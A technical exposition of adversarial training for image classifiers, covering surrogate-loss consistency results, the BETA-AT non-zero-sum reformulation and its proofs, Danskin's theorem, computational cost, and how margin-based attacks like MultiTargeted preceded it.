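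In a later comment, the reviewer disputed the premise about overfitting and was not convinced by results from a single dataset and network architecture. Even if both premises were true, they would identify a cause of one training failure without showing that minimising the standard objective leaves the worst-case error without a bound.

The reply also included an early version of the example with two outputs, one of which was supposed to be adversarial. In the notes, that output gives the correct class a probability slightly above one half, so the prediction is right and the example doesn't work. The published paper has the opposite signs, which fixes the example.

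Elsewhere, the notes define the "fundamental flaw" more narrowly, as the possibility that maximising cross-entropy fails to produce an adversarial example even when one exists and the maximum is reached. This narrower claim is true, but the published paper still kept the phrase "fundamental flaw" for the whole surrogate-based approach, along with the sentence about voided guarantees.

### From a low loss to the lowest error

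Consistency is a stronger guarantee than an upper bound. It means that as the surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, so does the error rate. Calibration is the same requirement applied to one input at a time. The two are equivalent in ordinary classification. Meunier and colleagues explain that if any function is allowed, choosing the best score at one input does not restrict the score at another, so minimising the loss separately at every input minimises the average loss.

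An attacker breaks this separation because the worst-case loss on an image depends on the scores throughout the region the attacker can reach, and the regions around different images overlap. A score that lowers the worst-case loss on a cat photograph may therefore raise it on a nearby dog photograph.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts an example from Meunier and colleagues in which minimizing the surrogate loss does not guarantee minimizing the error. Two equally common classes are both distributed uniformly over a ball of radius $R$. The attacker's budget is $2R$, enough to move any input to any other position in the ball. A classifier does best by giving the same answer everywhere, which is wrong half the time.

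Suppose a classifier's score is $1/n$ at the exact centre of the ball and $-1/n$ everywhere else, with a positive score meaning class 1. The attacker moves class-1 inputs away from the centre and class-2 inputs onto it. Every attack succeeds, so the error rate is 100%. But the cross-entropy is only $\ln(1 + e^{1/n})$, which is 0.744 for $n = 10$ and 0.698 for $n = 100$. As $n$ grows, the cross-entropy approaches its lowest achievable value of 0.693, while the error rate stays at twice its minimum.

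The upper bound holds throughout. The scaled loss is 1.07 for $n = 10$ and 1.007 for $n = 100$, both above the error of 1. But the lowest scaled loss is 1 while the lowest error is one half, so we can't use the bound to tell the best classifier from the worst.

Frank and Niles-Weed proved exactly which losses avoid this problem for every two-class data distribution. Write $\phi(\alpha)$ for the loss when the correct class leads by $\alpha$. Assuming that $\phi$ is continuous, never rises with $\alpha$ and falls to zero as $\alpha$ grows, it is adversarially consistent if and only if

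$$\inf_\alpha \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\big) < \phi(0).$$

The left-hand side is the lowest average loss when both classes are equally likely. The condition requires some nonzero score to give a strictly lower average loss in this case than a score of zero. With cross-entropy, a score of zero gives a loss of 0.693, while a score of 2 in favor of either class gives an average loss of 1.127. Cross-entropy fails the condition, as does every convex loss, because the average of a convex function at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value at zero.

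A loss that meets the condition must stop or nearly stop rising when the classifier is badly wrong. One example is the $\rho$-margin loss, which is 1 for any wrong answer, falls linearly to 0 as the lead grows from 0 to $\rho$, and stays there. Committing to an answer gives an average loss of one half, compared with 1 for staying at zero. Scores near zero therefore cannot be optimal, which rules out the classifier in the counterexample.

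### Earlier results and a correction

Bao and colleagues had earlier proved a negative result for much simpler classifiers. They studied two-class linear models whose weights have length 1, with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\gamma$, and showed that no convex loss is calibrated for this problem. An attack can reduce the correct class's lead by exactly $\gamma$, so the classifier is vulnerable wherever its lead is $\gamma$ or less. Where the classes are about equally likely, minimising a convex loss leads to scores near the decision boundary, where an attacker can change the answer. In one of their illustrations, with a budget of 0.1, the best linear classifier under a hinge loss left 10.4% of inputs vulnerable, compared with 1.2% under a calibrated non-convex loss.

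The original version of Bao and colleagues' paper also stated that calibration ensures consistency. Awasthi and colleagues proved that this is false when an attacker is present, and reported simulations in which several calibrated losses were not consistent. Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement and corrected their definition of calibration in a rewritten version. Their result about convex losses stands. Awasthi and colleagues extended it to certain one-layer neural networks and to the worst-case losses used in adversarial training, although Robey and colleagues describe the dispute as a challenge to that result.

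Awasthi and colleagues went on to argue that no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions about the data, but Frank and Niles-Weed later proved that the $\rho$-margin loss is. The results differ largely because they consider different sets of classifiers. Awasthi and colleagues mainly study restricted families such as linear models and small networks, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed allow any measurable function. A restricted family may contain no classifier that reaches the lowest surrogate loss on the data at hand. For several families, Awasthi and colleagues proved that the $\rho$-margin loss is consistent when the family does contain such a classifier.

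Meunier and colleagues proved their negative result for convex losses without restricting the family of classifiers. They also criticise earlier papers for counting a score of zero as an error for both classes, when a real classifier has to pick one class, and warn that this convention can lead to inaccurate results.

### When the data restore the guarantee

A loss is inconsistent if it fails for even one distribution, and the counterexample is unusual because its two classes are indistinguishable and its attacker is all-powerful. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) examines which distributions cause the failure. It shows that, for two-class data with a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also adversarially consistent if and only if the most robust classifier is essentially unique.

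"Essentially" means that two of the most robust classifiers may disagree in some region, provided that any mixture of their answers there is equally robust. The counterexample violates this condition because always answering "class 1" and always answering "class 2" are both optimal, but a mixture of them can be wrong every time. For two bell curves of equal width whose means are 2 units apart, the condition holds when the budget is below 1 and fails at 1 or above, where the attacker can close the distance between the means. Frank also points to a distribution for which it fails at every positive budget, although the best ordinary classifier is unique.

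The condition isn't needed when some classifier can resist every attack, which is the case if inputs from different classes are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart. For CIFAR-10 with the usual budget, this separation requires any two images of different classes to differ by more than 16 steps in at least one of their 3,072 colour values. That is plausible for clear photographs of different objects, though ambiguous images or wrong labels could violate it.

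In this case the simple chain of bounds is enough. Multiplying the logits of a classifier that resists every attack by a large enough number brings its worst-case loss as close to zero as desired. The lowest possible loss is therefore zero, and driving $S$ or $B$ to zero drives $R$ to zero. The argument works for any number of classes and for both standard adversarial training and BETA-AT.

A theorem about what happens as the loss approaches zero is less useful for the networks that people train in practice. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified at least 54.2% of test images under attack, so its average worst-case cross-entropy on the test set was at least 0.38. The network may also be unable to represent the classifier that resists every attack.

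When the loss is above its minimum, a bound on the excess error in terms of the excess loss is useful. Frank (2025) proved such bounds for the losses used in adversarial training in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. In the ordinary setting without attacks, for example, if the more likely of two classes has a probability of at least 0.9 at every input, the excess error is at most about 2.7 times the excess cross-entropy. If that probability can be as low as 0.6, the factor rises to about 50.

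Frank's 2025 paper extends this kind of linear bound to attacked data, under mild conditions on the loss. The requirement on the probabilities then applies after an optimal attack has made the two classes as hard as possible to tell apart. Even data with very clear labels may fail this requirement if the attacker's budget is large enough to make some inputs ambiguous. Frank also gives a bound for any distribution on which the loss is adversarially consistent, including for convex losses, but the form of this bound depends on the distribution. It is still an open question whether any of these bounds is the best possible.

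### Does the theory cover BETA-AT?

None of these theorems is stated for BETA-AT, and Robey and colleagues left a consistency analysis of their method to future work. For two classes, however, the results apply directly because BETA-AT and standard adversarial training have the same objective. BETA-AT with cross-entropy is therefore consistent on exactly the two-class distributions where standard adversarial training is.

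BETA-AT isn't consistent for every distribution either, even with more than two classes. The counterexample can be extended with any number of classes that never occur in the data. If the classifier gives them very low logits, BETA-AT's loss still approaches 0.693 while every attack succeeds. No classifier can achieve a lower loss there, because any lead that protects one of the two real classes exposes the other. The failure comes from the convex loss that the defender still minimises, so giving the attacker the right objective does not fix it.

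Positive results for more than two classes exist for other losses. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* introduces smooth adversarial versions of "comp-sum" losses, a family that includes cross-entropy, and proves bounds for classifiers chosen from restricted sets. Extending these bounds to BETA-AT would require a separate proof.

### A robust equilibrium that training may not reach

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, attribute the problem to how the players take turns. They study a zero-sum game in which both players use the same surrogate, the hinge loss, and the defender chooses a two-class linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. The input features are independent within each class, and feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other. A feature is "non-robust"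 if the attacker's budget is at least $|\mu_i|$, so that an attack can cancel or reverse its mean.

In each round of training, the attacker finds the best perturbations against the current classifier, and the defender then fully refits the classifier to the perturbed data. For example, a feature might average 0.01 in the positive class, with a perturbation budget of 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker subtracts 0.02, the average becomes −0.01, and the defender refits with a negative weight. The attacker then adds 0.02 to the original feature, the average becomes 0.03, and refitting makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier never converges if there are enough such features and the penalty on the weights is strong enough.

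Yet the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The equilibrium classifier is provably unique and gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. The equilibrium attacker shifts each of these features just enough to bring its average to zero in both classes, rather than as far as possible, so the defender has no reason to use them.

Balcan and colleagues tested adversarial training on synthetic data with one robust feature, which agreed with the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak, non-robust features. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% robust accuracy. They then substituted the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimised that loss directly. This produced a classifier with 70% accuracy on both measures, as expected if it relied on the robust feature alone.

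This model is evidence against the idea that a shared surrogate is always the source of the problem. The surrogate game has a robust solution. With two classes, an attacker who maximises the margin chooses the same worst-case perturbations as one who maximises the surrogate loss, so switching to BETA-AT's attacker objective would not change the alternation.

It is less clear how far the warning extends to real training. The proofs assume that the defender refits completely after each attack, whereas standard adversarial training usually takes one gradient step. In an experiment with handwritten zeros and ones, Balcan and colleagues found that alternating training and direct minimisation had similar robust accuracy when the defender took one step per attack. The accuracy of alternating training was about 10 points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. By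 Danskin's theorem, a single step is the same under both methods, which may explain the result. Further steps against the same perturbation use an attack computed for an earlier version of the model.

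## How does the non-zero-sum reformulation work?

Robey and colleagues start from the ideal problem, in which the attacker maximizes the classification error and the defender minimizes it. They then give the players separate objectives, so that the attacker optimizes the margin and the defender minimizes cross-entropy. Only the change to the defender's objective is an approximation.

### From one objective to two

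The ideal problem nests a maximum inside a minimum. The same problem can take the form of two linked problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\eta^*)_i \neq y\big\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\eta)_i \neq y\big\}.$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem in which some variables must solve a second optimisation problem. The defender chooses the weights in the upper level. In the lower level, the attacker sees those weights and picks a perturbation for each image. The game is still zero-sum and the error is still flat, but this form shows that the defender receives only the attacker's perturbation, not its score. The attacker can therefore maximise any other function that yields a perturbation with the same classification error.

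Robey and colleagues choose the largest negative margin. With $M_j(x+\eta)$ for the margin of wrong class $j$ at the perturbed image, the constraint becomes

$$\eta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}\; \max_{j\neq y}\; M_j(x+\eta).$$

The margin works as the attacker's objective because its sign distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. "Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game" describes the general principle as having the attacker maximise a lower bound on the error, but that isn't quite the reason. The constant 0 is also a lower bound on the error, and maximising it would be useless to an attacker. The margin itself can exceed the error, since it can be 3 when the error is at most 1.

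The largest margin also identifies the perturbation that comes closest to fooling the classifier when none succeeds. In that case the classification error is zero for every perturbation, so all of them solve the attacker's original problem of maximizing it, including no change at all. A defender who trained on the unchanged photograph would learn nothing about how close the attack had come.

Finally, the defender's classification error gives way to cross-entropy:

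$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta^*), y\big),$$

with the attacker's constraint as before. Robey and colleagues justify this step by treating the perturbed images as an ordinary training set, on which cross-entropy is the normal substitute. The result is the objective $B(\theta)$ from the chain of bounds, apart from the factor $\ln 2$.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

Proposition 1, the paper's one formal result, justifies the attacker's substitution. Let $M^*$ be the largest value of $M_j(x+\eta)$ over all wrong classes $j$ and all allowed perturbations $\eta$, and let $\eta^*$ be a perturbation that reaches it. If $M^* > 0$, then $x+\eta^*$ is an adversarial example. If $M^* \le 0$, no adversarial example exists for that image. In both cases, $\eta^*$ maximises the classification error.

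If $M^*$ is positive, some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct class at $x+\eta^*$, so the classifier is wrong and the error is 1, its maximum. If $M^*$ is negative, the correct class has the highest logit at every allowed perturbation, so the error is always 0 and every allowed perturbation, including $\eta^*$, maximises it.

The published proof stops there, although the proposition also covers $M^* = 0$, where a wrong class exactly ties with the correct one. What happens then depends on how the classifier breaks ties:

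- If a tie counts as a right answer, the proposition holds as stated.
- If a tie counts as an error, $\eta^*$ still maximises the error, but the claim that no adversarial example exists is false.
- If the lowest-numbered class wins, as in much software, the proposition can fail altogether. Let the correct class be number 2. One perturbation produces a tie with class 3, another produces a tie with class 1, and no perturbation does better. Both have a margin of zero, so the attacker may return the first, which the classifier gets right, even though the second would have fooled it.

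Exact ties are rare enough that this has little practical effect. A convention that counts ties as right answers repairs the statement.

### Why the payoffs no longer sum to zero

The attacker now maximizes the margin, and the defender minimizes cross-entropy. In the three-class example with a budget of 0.8, one perturbation gives a largest margin of −0.2 and a cross-entropy of 0.970, while another gives a largest margin of +0.131 and a cross-entropy of 0.920. Switching from the first to the second makes the classifier go from right to wrong and raises the attacker's score by 0.331, but it also lowers the defender's loss by 0.050. Both players do better by their own measure, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

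With two classes, the scores still don't add up to zero, but the players' interests remain exactly opposed.

### The attack and the training loop

The largest margin has a kink wherever one wrong class overtakes another. Robey and colleagues avoid these kinks by exchanging the two maximisations. Finding the best perturbation for each class and then the best class gives the same answer as maximising over both at once, a step that *A message to the AC* spells out for a reviewer. The attacker can therefore solve $K-1$ separate problems, each with a single, fixed target. This is BETA, the Best Targeted Attack:

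1. For each wrong class $j$, draw a random perturbation $\eta_j$ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of $M_j$ with respect to the colour values of $x+\eta_j$, take a step that raises $M_j$, and cut back anything that leaves the budget or the valid range of colours.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times for every wrong class.
4. Compare the margins $M_j(x+\eta_j)$ and return the perturbation with the largest.

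Step 2 can use any standard optimiser, such as Adam or RMSprop. The published pseudocode also runs a search on the correct class, but an implementation can skip it because that class's margin over itself is always zero, which leaves no gradient to follow.

BETA-AT puts the attack inside a training loop:

1. Draw a training image, or in practice a small batch.
2. Run BETA on it with the current weights.
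3. Compute the cross-entropy at the perturbation that BETA returns.
4. Take the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, holding the perturbation fixed, and update the weights.
5. Return to step 1.

For the earlier cat photograph, with ten classes and ten steps per search, BETA runs nine searches, one for each wrong class, and takes 90 gradient steps in all. Suppose the searches end with margins of +0.5 for dog, +0.3 for frog and −1.0 for each of the other seven classes. BETA selects the dog perturbation because it has the largest margin. Suppose also that this perturbation produces the logits from the earlier example, with a cross-entropy of 1.20. BETA-AT then makes one weight update, which mainly raises the cat score and lowers the dog score on that altered photograph. It discards the other eight perturbations, including the one for frog, which also fools the classifier.

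Proposition 1 doesn't require nine searches, because a single search can seek the same exact maximum by always increasing whichever margin is currently largest, using no more computation than PGD. Running separate searches protects against a bad starting point, like the one that trapped the single search in the toy classifier of Gowal and colleagues.

### What training costs

For the same number of steps, BETA takes $K-1$ times as many gradient steps on the pixels as PGD. The ratio for a full training step is slightly lower, because each method also computes one gradient for the weights. With ten classes and ten steps, BETA-AT computes 91 gradients per image and PGD-10 training computes 11. If each gradient takes about the same time to compute, BETA-AT requires about 8.3 times as much computation. The searches are independent, so a large enough processor can run them in parallel, but the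 total computation stays the same.

In an appendix, Robey and colleagues plot the running time of one pass through the training data against robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. They compare BETA-AT with PGD and TRADES, a training method that penalises a network for changing its output under attack, running each with 5, 10 and 20 steps. They describe BETA-AT as "significantly more resource intensive" than the other two, but find that it tends to do better, particularly in losing less accuracy between the best and the last weights of a run. They had described the extra running time to reviewers more mildly, as "slightly longer epochs".

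The plot doesn't compare BETA-AT and PGD at the same number of gradient steps. The shortest BETA-AT run takes 45 steps on the pixels per image (nine searches of five steps each), while the longest PGD run takes 20. A matched comparison would need PGD with about 45 steps.

The cost grows in proportion to the number of classes:

| Classes | Searches per image | Steps on the pixels, at ten per search | Training cost relative to PGD-10 |
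|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 99 | 990 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 9,990 | 908 |

A training run that takes a day with PGD-10 would take about three months with the non-zero-sum method on a hundred classes, and two and a half years on a thousand. A reviewer foresaw this problem, and the authors agreed in *A message to the AC*. They left faster algorithms to future work, noting that standard adversarial training had also been slow at first. Searching over only the few most likely wrong classes would save time, but the second half of Proposition 1 would then cover only those classes.

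### Using all the perturbations

Discarding all but one of the perturbations looks wasteful, and Robey and colleagues propose a smooth variant, SBETA-AT, that keeps them all. It runs the same searches and then minimises a weighted average of the cross-entropies at all $K-1$ perturbations. If $M_j$ now stands for the margin that the search for class $j$ reached, the weights are

$$\lambda_j = \frac{e^{\mu M_j}}{\sum_{k\neq y} e^{\mu M_k}}.$$

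This is the softmax function, which also turns logits into probabilities. The constant $\mu$ sets how strongly the average favours the largest margin. In the cat example, $\mu = 1$ gives dog a weight of 30%, frog 24% and each of the other classes 6.6%. With $\mu = 10$, dog gets 88%, frog 12% and the rest almost nothing.

The weights come from a smoothed version of the attacker's choice of class. Picking the largest margin is the same as choosing non-negative weights that sum to 1 and maximise $\sum_j \lambda_j M_j$, because the best choice puts all the weight on the largest margin. Robey and colleagues add the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j \lambda_j \ln \lambda_j$, divided by $\mu$. Entropy is higher when the weights are more even, so the best choice is now a spread, namely the softmax weights. The value of the smoothed problem is

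$$\frac{1}{\mu}\ln \sum_{j\neq y} e^{\mu M_j},$$

a function known as log-sum-exp. The appendix presents it as a lower bound on the largest margin, on the ground that entropy is positive. This gets the sign wrong. The smoothed problem adds the positive quantity, so its value can't be lower than the original. If $M$ is the largest of the $K-1$ margins, the argument that bounded cross-entropy as a soft maximum gives

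$$M \;\le\; \frac{1}{\mu}\ln \sum_{j\neq y} e^{\mu M_j} \;\le\; M + \frac{\ln(K-1)}{\mu}.$$

For the cat photograph $M$ is 0.5, and the smoothed value is 1.72 with $\mu = 1$ and 0.513 with $\mu = 10$.

The smoothed value is an upper bound, so it can't support Robey and colleagues' statement that smoothing keeps the guarantee that the attacker raises the classification error. They rely on it being a lower bound. For example, with $\mu = 1$ and all nine margins at −0.5, the smoothed value is +1.70 although every attack has failed. Subtracting $\ln(K-1)/\mu$ would turn it into a true lower bound, and the weighted average $\sum_j \lambda_j M_j$ is also a lower bound.

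Despite the mistake, the attacker still maximises every margin separately, as in BETA, because each perturbation appears in only one term of the sum and that term rises with the perturbation's margin. But the defender loses BETA-AT's guarantee that the scaled loss is never below the worst-case error, because an average that includes failed attacks can be lower. Suppose the dog search ends with a margin of 0.05 and a cross-entropy of 0.72, while the other eight end with margins of −1 and cross-entropies of 0.40. With $\mu = 1$, the weighted average cross-entropy is 0.48, or 0.70 after scaling, although the worst-case error is 1.

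SBETA-AT doesn't save any searches either, as a reviewer pointed out. *A message to the AC* replies that it was meant to get more use out of each perturbation and might be needed when the number of classes is very large. SBETA-AT needs slightly more computation than BETA-AT because the weight update has to pass through nine perturbed images instead of one. The algorithm was published without any training results.

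### What Proposition 1 leaves open

Proposition 1 is about the exact maximum of the margin. A deep network's margins aren't concave functions of the pixels, so a search for that maximum can stop at a lower peak.

The reviewer who questioned the assumption of an exact solution also asked whether the proposition extends to approximate ones. The authors answered that it concerns only the optimum, and repeated that PGD has the same limitation. They summarised their case by saying that maximising the classification error is correct but intractable, maximising cross-entropy is tractable but incorrect, and maximising the margin is both correct and tractable. "Tractable" here means only that gradient steps are possible.

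According to the authors' notes, the reviewer also claimed that the proposition is false for non-concave problems. They were right to reject this, since the proof never uses concavity. It only requires that a maximum exists, which the continuity of the logits ensures.

One half of the proposition holds even if the search is imperfect. Any perturbation with a positive margin is an adversarial example, whether or not a better one exists, but a negative margin doesn't rule out adversarial examples unless the search has reached the maximum. If a search is known to come within $\delta$ of the highest margin, $M^*$, it finds an adversarial example whenever $M^*$ is above $\delta$. With ten classes and $\delta = 0.1$, it could miss only adversarial examples with margins up to 0.1, whereas an exact maximiser of cross-entropy could in the worst case miss one with a margin of nearly 2.20. However,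 running BETA doesn't determine the value of $\delta$.

### The perturbation moves with the weights

BETA-AT holds the perturbation fixed while it updates the weights, as standard adversarial training does. But the best perturbation depends on the weights, and the defender's true objective is $F(\theta) = \ell(\theta, \eta^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta,\eta^*) + \Big(\frac{\partial \eta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\eta\, \ell(\theta,\eta^*).$$

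BETA-AT computes the first part and omits the second, which accounts for the movement of the perturbation.

In the zero-sum problem, the second part of the gradient is zero. The attacker has already maximised $\ell$, so moving the perturbation slightly in any direction the budget allows doesn't change $\ell$ to first order. This is the reasoning behind Danskin's theorem. BETA's attacker has maximised the margin of only one class, but the cross-entropy also depends on the margins of the others, so moving the perturbation can still change the loss. Abolfazli, Sharifi and colleagues (2025) give the two-part gradient for general bilevel problems in *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization*. They use adversarial training as an example and note that the bilevel problem reduces to the min-max problem when the attack's objective is the training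 loss with its sign reversed.

The omitted part can be large enough to reverse the direction of the update. This happens in a ten-class version of the three-class example with one trainable parameter, $\theta$. The correct class still has logit $-x_2$, one wrong class has $\theta x_1$, and the other eight have $-x_1$. The starting point is $(0,-1)$ and the $\ell_2$ budget is 0.8, as before. At $\theta = 1.2$, BETA targets the class with logit $\theta x_1$. Holding the perturbation fixed gives a slope of +0.160, so BETA-AT lowers $\theta$. Including the omitted part, −0.248, gives the true slope of −0.089. Lowering $\theta$ to 1.1 raises BETA-AT's objective from 1.597 to 1.609.

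The objective rises because the attacker responds to a smaller $\theta$ by moving a shorter distance sideways, which leaves the other eight classes with higher scores. The update still improves robustness by the attacker's measure, because it reduces the largest margin from 0.250 to 0.189. Following the full gradient would have strengthened the attack. Leaving out the second part of the gradient is therefore an error if the aim is to minimise the stated objective, but not necessarily if the aim is robustness.

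Unlike in the min-max problem, the training loss here can jump as $\theta$ changes, as it does for the same classifier. When $\theta$ falls below 1, BETA switches its target to one of the eight other classes and the perturbation jumps to the opposite side. The largest margin stays at 0.131 through the switch, but the cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation rises from 1.63 to 2.35. The worst-case cross-entropy that standard adversarial training minimises has no such jumps if the loss is continuous. Robey and colleagues call their problem differentiable almost everywhere, which is compatible with jumps, but gradients don't capture them.

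The omitted part is zero in some cases. With two classes, the perturbation with the largest margin also has the highest cross-entropy, so the zero-sum argument applies. The omitted part is also zero if the best perturbation stays at the same corner of the $\ell_\infty$ budget when the weights change slightly. This happens when the winning margin rises steadily as each colour value moves towards one of its limits, because the best perturbation then puts every value at a limit. This is normal for a linear classifier. In a deep network, some of the 3,072 values may lie strictly between their limits, and those can move when the weights change. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation can move along the boundary of the ball, as in the ten-class example.

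A program that takes a fixed number of sign steps from a given starting point returns the same perturbation after a small enough change in the weights. Differentiating through it would therefore give zero for the omitted part almost everywhere. The weights still affect the perturbation, but in jumps, as they do the classification error, which is also flat between jumps.

Computing the missing part takes a lot of computation. The standard formula uses the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's objective with respect to the colour values, which has about 9.4 million entries for one CIFAR-10 image and must be invertible. In a ReLU network, the logits are piecewise linear in the colour values, so the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist and the formula breaks down. Abolfazli and colleagues avoid the inversion and allow non-convex lower-level problems by requiring only that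 the lower-level gradient be zero. For an attacker, poor local maxima and even minima would also satisfy that condition. Their method doesn't constrain the lower-level variable, so it would have to be changed to handle a perturbation budget. They tested it on synthetic problems and a data-cleaning task.

### Is Danskin's theorem safe for standard training?

Standard adversarial training has a stronger justification, though a weaker one than Mądry and colleagues thought. By the general form of Danskin's theorem, the slope of the worst-case loss in a direction $d$ is the largest value of $d \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, \eta)$ among all the perturbations that attain the maximum. If only one perturbation attains it, the gradient there is the gradient of the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues added a corollary that when there are several, stepping against the gradient at any one of them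 lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient isn't zero. They showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample that works at every learning rate. Fabian Latorre and Volkan Cevher co-wrote both this paper and the BETA paper. Cevher gives a very simple version of the counterexample in a lecture for *Mathematics of Data* (2023). Let the loss be $\theta\eta$ with $\eta$ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\eta$ maximises the loss. If the attack returns $\eta = 1$, the gradient is 1, so a gradient descent step makes $\theta$ negative and raises the worst-case loss.

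Exact ties like this one may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem at ordinary step sizes. At $\theta = 0.01$ the gradient is correct, but a step of 0.1 overshoots the kink and raises the worst-case loss from 0.01 to 0.09. Near-ties seem to be common, because in a seminar talk on the paper by Robey and colleagues, Cevher showed that attacks from different starting points reach perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses.

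As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds several adversarial examples for each image and combines their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi uses several because making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example may leave it less robust to others. BETA already produces $K-1$ perturbations per image that such a method could combine, but BETA-AT passes only one to the defender.

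Inexact attacks weaken the justification further. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case where a suboptimal perturbation produces a gradient of zero, so training can't proceed. Mądry and colleagues partly addressed the problem of inexact attacks. If PGD stops at a local peak, they apply the theorem to a smaller region where that peak is the highest point, and the update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. For BETA-AT, the argument works only where the omitted part is zero.

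Adversarial training still works in practice, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training when the networks had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals using statistics of the current batch. With ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD did better, and they had no theoretical explanation for this. Cevher told students that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice. The term that BETA-AT omits may be equally harmless, but Robey and colleagues left a convergence analysis and more sophisticated bilevel methods to future work.

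## Which parts of the proposal were new?

Most of the ideas in the non-zero-sum proposal are older than the paper. Attacks that maximise a margin date from 2016, and researchers were training networks on them by 2020. Researchers working on spam filters had been giving the attacker and defender different objectives since 2009. Robey and colleagues added a derivation that connects these ideas to the classification error for any number of classes. They also claimed that a mismatched attacker causes robust overfitting.

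### Margin attacks

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner compared seven objectives for an attacker, including cross-entropy and what is now usually called the Carlini-Wagner loss. That loss is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the class the attacker wants, cut off at zero once the attacker's class leads. Gowal and colleagues note that it is close to the margin. They found that cross-entropy and the margin worked about equally well on most networks, with the margin slightly ahead on some.

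In October 2019 they published MultiTargeted, the attack that maximises each wrong class's margin separately. It is almost the same program as BETA:

| | MultiTargeted (2019) | BETA (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of each search | target's logit minus correct logit | the same |
| Classes searched | all wrong classes, or only the highest-scoring few | all wrong classes |
| Starting point | random, within the budget | the same |
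| Update | any optimiser (Adam in the experiments) | any optimiser (such as Adam or RMSprop) |
| After each step | return to the allowed set | the same |
| Searches per class | one or more | one |
| Perturbation kept | one that raises the classification error | the end point with the largest margin |

The difference in the last row matters for training. If every search fails, MultiTargeted returns the unchanged image when it uses the classification error as its test, whereas BETA returns the perturbation that came closest to succeeding.

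MultiTargeted can also limit the computation needed for many classes by targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong ones. With this restriction, it beat tuned PGD with the same total number of steps on three of four CIFAR-10 networks and on all three ImageNet networks tested. The same restriction would cut BETA's searches from 999 to two on a problem with a thousand classes.

Robey and colleagues compare Proposition 1 with a theorem about MultiTargeted, noting that the theorem covers only linear functions while their proposition covers any function. But the theorem shows that a search finds the best perturbation, while Proposition 1 assumes that it has been found and describes what it achieves. Gowal and colleagues proved the theorem for one search per wrong class, with a linear classifier and a convex budget. Each margin is then a linear function of the pixels, so a search can't get stuck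 at a local maximum below the best one.

How well separate searches work on a deep network depends on how close to linear the network is near each image. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is nearly linear there, and MultiTargeted reduced its accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for tuned PGD. Their MNIST network is not nearly linear, and PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. In each comparison, both attacks used the same number of steps.

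The targeted attack in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) follows the same plan. It divides each margin by a gap between other logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. In *A message to the AC*, the authors agreed with a reviewer that margin losses for finding adversarial examples were "not new", but maintained that using the multi-targeted approach for training was new.

### Training on margin attacks

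Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, came close to this combination. They aimed to increase the distance from each training image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. For each image that the classifier gets right, the attack looks for the shortest perturbation that succeeds, and the defender minimises cross-entropy at the perturbed image. The budget therefore varies from image to image, up to a limit. They also stated the fact behind Proposition 1, that the sign of the largest margin shows whether the classifier is right.

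In place of the largest margin, however, their attack uses a smooth version:

$$S = \ln \sum_{j\neq y} e^{M_j}.$$

Ding and colleagues chose $S$ because the gradient of the largest margin jumps whenever one wrong class overtakes another, which made training unstable. They showed that $S$ exceeds the largest margin by at most $\ln(K-1)$ and that its gradient always points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient. Cross-entropy equals $\ln(1+e^S)$, so $S$ and cross-entropy rank all perturbations identically. In the three-class example with a budget of 0.8, $S$ is 0.493 at the point with the highest cross-entropy, which the classifier gets right, and 0.411 at the point it gets wrong.

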